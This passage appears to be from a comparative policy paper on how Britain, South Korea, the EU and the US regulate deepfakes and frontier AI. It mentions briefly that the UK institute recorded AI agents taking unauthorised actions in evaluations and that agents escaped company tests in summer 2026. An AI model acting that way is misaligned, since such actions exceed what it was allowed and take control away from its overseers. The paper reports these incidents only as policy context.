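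Britain's Labour government promised an AI bill in July 2024, in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. The first version was narrow and would have required developers to submit their models to the AI Security Institute, a state body, for testing. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, ministers had postponed the bill by June 2025 to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, and were planning a broader one that would also cover copyright. The report also cites a survey in which 88% of Britons wanted the government to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks, so public indifference doesn't explain the delay.

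Twenty months after the King's Speech there was still no bill, although the government had said that frontier AI needed primary legislation, as Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* points out. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Backbench MPs' bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked.

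Britain has nevertheless built expertise in advanced AI. Ministers set up the institute in 2023 to study it, so the institute did not grow out of enforcing deepfake laws. It tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised actions across ten of its own evaluation runs.

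Developers can refuse to give the institute access to their models. The Trump administration also blocked testers outside the United States from frontier models for a time, but the institute had resumed testing by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the institute finds a dangerous model, it can warn ministers and publish its findings, but it has no statutory power to stop a release.

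Britain responded to the incidents of summer 2026 with more money and plans. In October Narayan announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill to address loss of control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He cited £500 million of new funding, partly for testing frontier AI, and asked companies to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement did not include a frontier bill.

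### South Korea's two laws of 2024

In August 2024 South Korean media reported that users of the messaging app Telegram were trading faked sexual images of classmates, teachers and other women they knew. By the end of September the National Assembly had made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years.

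Three months later the same legislature passed the AI Framework Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea's AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). The Act requires companies to label realistic AI-made content and sets rules for AI used in fields where it could significantly affect people's rights or safety. It also puts safety duties on developers of "high-performance" AI, which the government identifies partly by the computing power used in training.

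These duties placed almost no burden on companies at first. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model met the high-performance criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials promised at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Officials also called the frontier duties a world first, which is true only among individual countries because the EU's duties had started to apply five months earlier.

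Accounts of the Act's purpose differ. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) describes it as centred on deepfakes and misinformation, while The Korea Herald reports that it mainly aims to help the domestic AI industry grow. Mok's critical *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026) blames politicians' wish to be at the forefront and an "AI safety bug" they caught when Seoul hosted an international AI summit in 2024. All three motives may have helped the Act pass. The deepfake scandal could explain the labelling rules, but the summit better explains the safety duties on high-performance models.

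South Korean legislators filed 477 bills that mention AI in the 29 months to October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Nine bills to amend the Framework Act were introduced between June 22 and August 3. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, while others cover AI agents, labelling, workers and children, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

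In November, South Korea's presidential committee on AI strategy adopted principles for AI legislation. Under them, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. They should legislate quickly when misuse of AI poses a real and present danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. These principles come close to making it government policy that present harms should come first. The committee assigned the issue of superintelligence to a task force, which has until June 2027 to identify ten ways to strengthen the national AI plan.

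### The four records side by side

| | Law on visible harms | What prompted it | Law on catastrophic risk | What prompted or delayed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Ban on nudification tools and AI-made child abuse material, from December 2026 | Grok scandal, from December 2025 | Systemic-risk duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Added after ChatGPT's release |
| Britain | Crimes of sharing (2023 Act) and creating (2025 Act) sexual deepfakes | Law-reform review and campaigns | None; a bill promised in July 2024 had not appeared by early December 2026 | Delayed to match US policy and protect investment |
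| South Korea | Longer sentences, and crimes of possessing and watching, September 2024 | Telegram scandal, August 2024 | Duties on high-performance AI since January 2026 | Probably the Seoul summit |
| United States | Federal crime and removal duty, 2025, and many state laws | Cases in schools, among others | Three state laws by mid-2026; no federal law by early December | Vetoes, lobbying and federal opposition |

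### How the explanations fare abroad

Vivid cases speed up laws on visible harms. South Korea acted within about a month of its scandal and the EU within about seven months. But legislators can also act on dangers they have not seen. The EU and South Korea both regulated the most capable models in 2024, two years before AI agents escaped from company tests. AI was prominent in the news at the time, though the news was not about a catastrophe. This fits the American evidence that salience mainly determines which subjects legislators take up.

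The economic cost of a law explains more of what happened afterwards. The EU's high-risk duties would have burdened many European businesses, and legislators postponed them. Its systemic-risk duties fall on a few developers, mostly foreign, and stayed on schedule. South Korea's frontier duties initially applied to nobody, and Britain shelved a bill that might have deterred American investors. Cost is less useful for explaining the EU's willingness to enforce heavy duties against American companies while their government objects to foreign regulation of them. Where developers are based is not a sufficient explanation either, since California is home to most of them and still passed a frontier law.

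The principle that present harms should come first fits South Korea's policy better than the EU's record. Had EU legislators followed it, they would not have delayed protections for job applicants. Even in South Korea, the principle may partly serve to justify limiting regulation, because the same framework calls for ministries to avoid adding to companies' burdens.

The incidents of summer 2026 became public everywhere at about the same time, so governments' responses to them can also be compared. The EU could send formal questions within weeks because it already had the power to do so. Britain offered money and possible amendments, South Korea set up a task force, and American governors issued orders and recommendations. By early December none of these governments had enacted a new frontier law in response. Regulating before a disaster therefore gives officials powers they can use when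 one comes close, although EU officials still had to learn about some incidents from the press.

Other jurisdictions mostly resemble Britain more than the EU. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules as of July 30, 2026, in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only the EU had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. Vivid harms may explain part of that difference. Another possible reason is that a country can prosecute its own residents more easily than it can license or tax a company based elsewhere.

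### Three cases that influenced one another

Three cases are too few to show which institution or motive led to the different outcomes, because they differ in too many ways at once. British governments usually control a majority in the House of Commons and most of its timetable, so a bill that ministers drop normally fails. In South Korea, any ten members of the single-chamber National Assembly can file a bill, which helps explain the 477 bills. EU laws need the agreement of a multiparty Parliament and enough national governments. Britain has leading AI laboratories and seeks American investment, South Korea wants its own companies to catch up, and the EU has a few developers behind the frontier.

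The cases also influenced one another. South Korea passed its law after the EU did, and after hosting the follow-up to Britain's AI summit. Britain delayed its bill because of the United States. Governments that copy or avoid one another's choices provide less evidence than governments that decide separately.

A better study would compare how different legislatures responded to the same shock. The Grok scandal, for example, reached dozens of countries within days. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, while France, Germany and Britain opened investigations. Researchers could record how long each legislature took to act, whether a suitable bill was already under way, and who had the power to introduce one. They could not yet do the same for catastrophic risk with Schwab and colleagues' sample, because only one of its twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to evaluate models.
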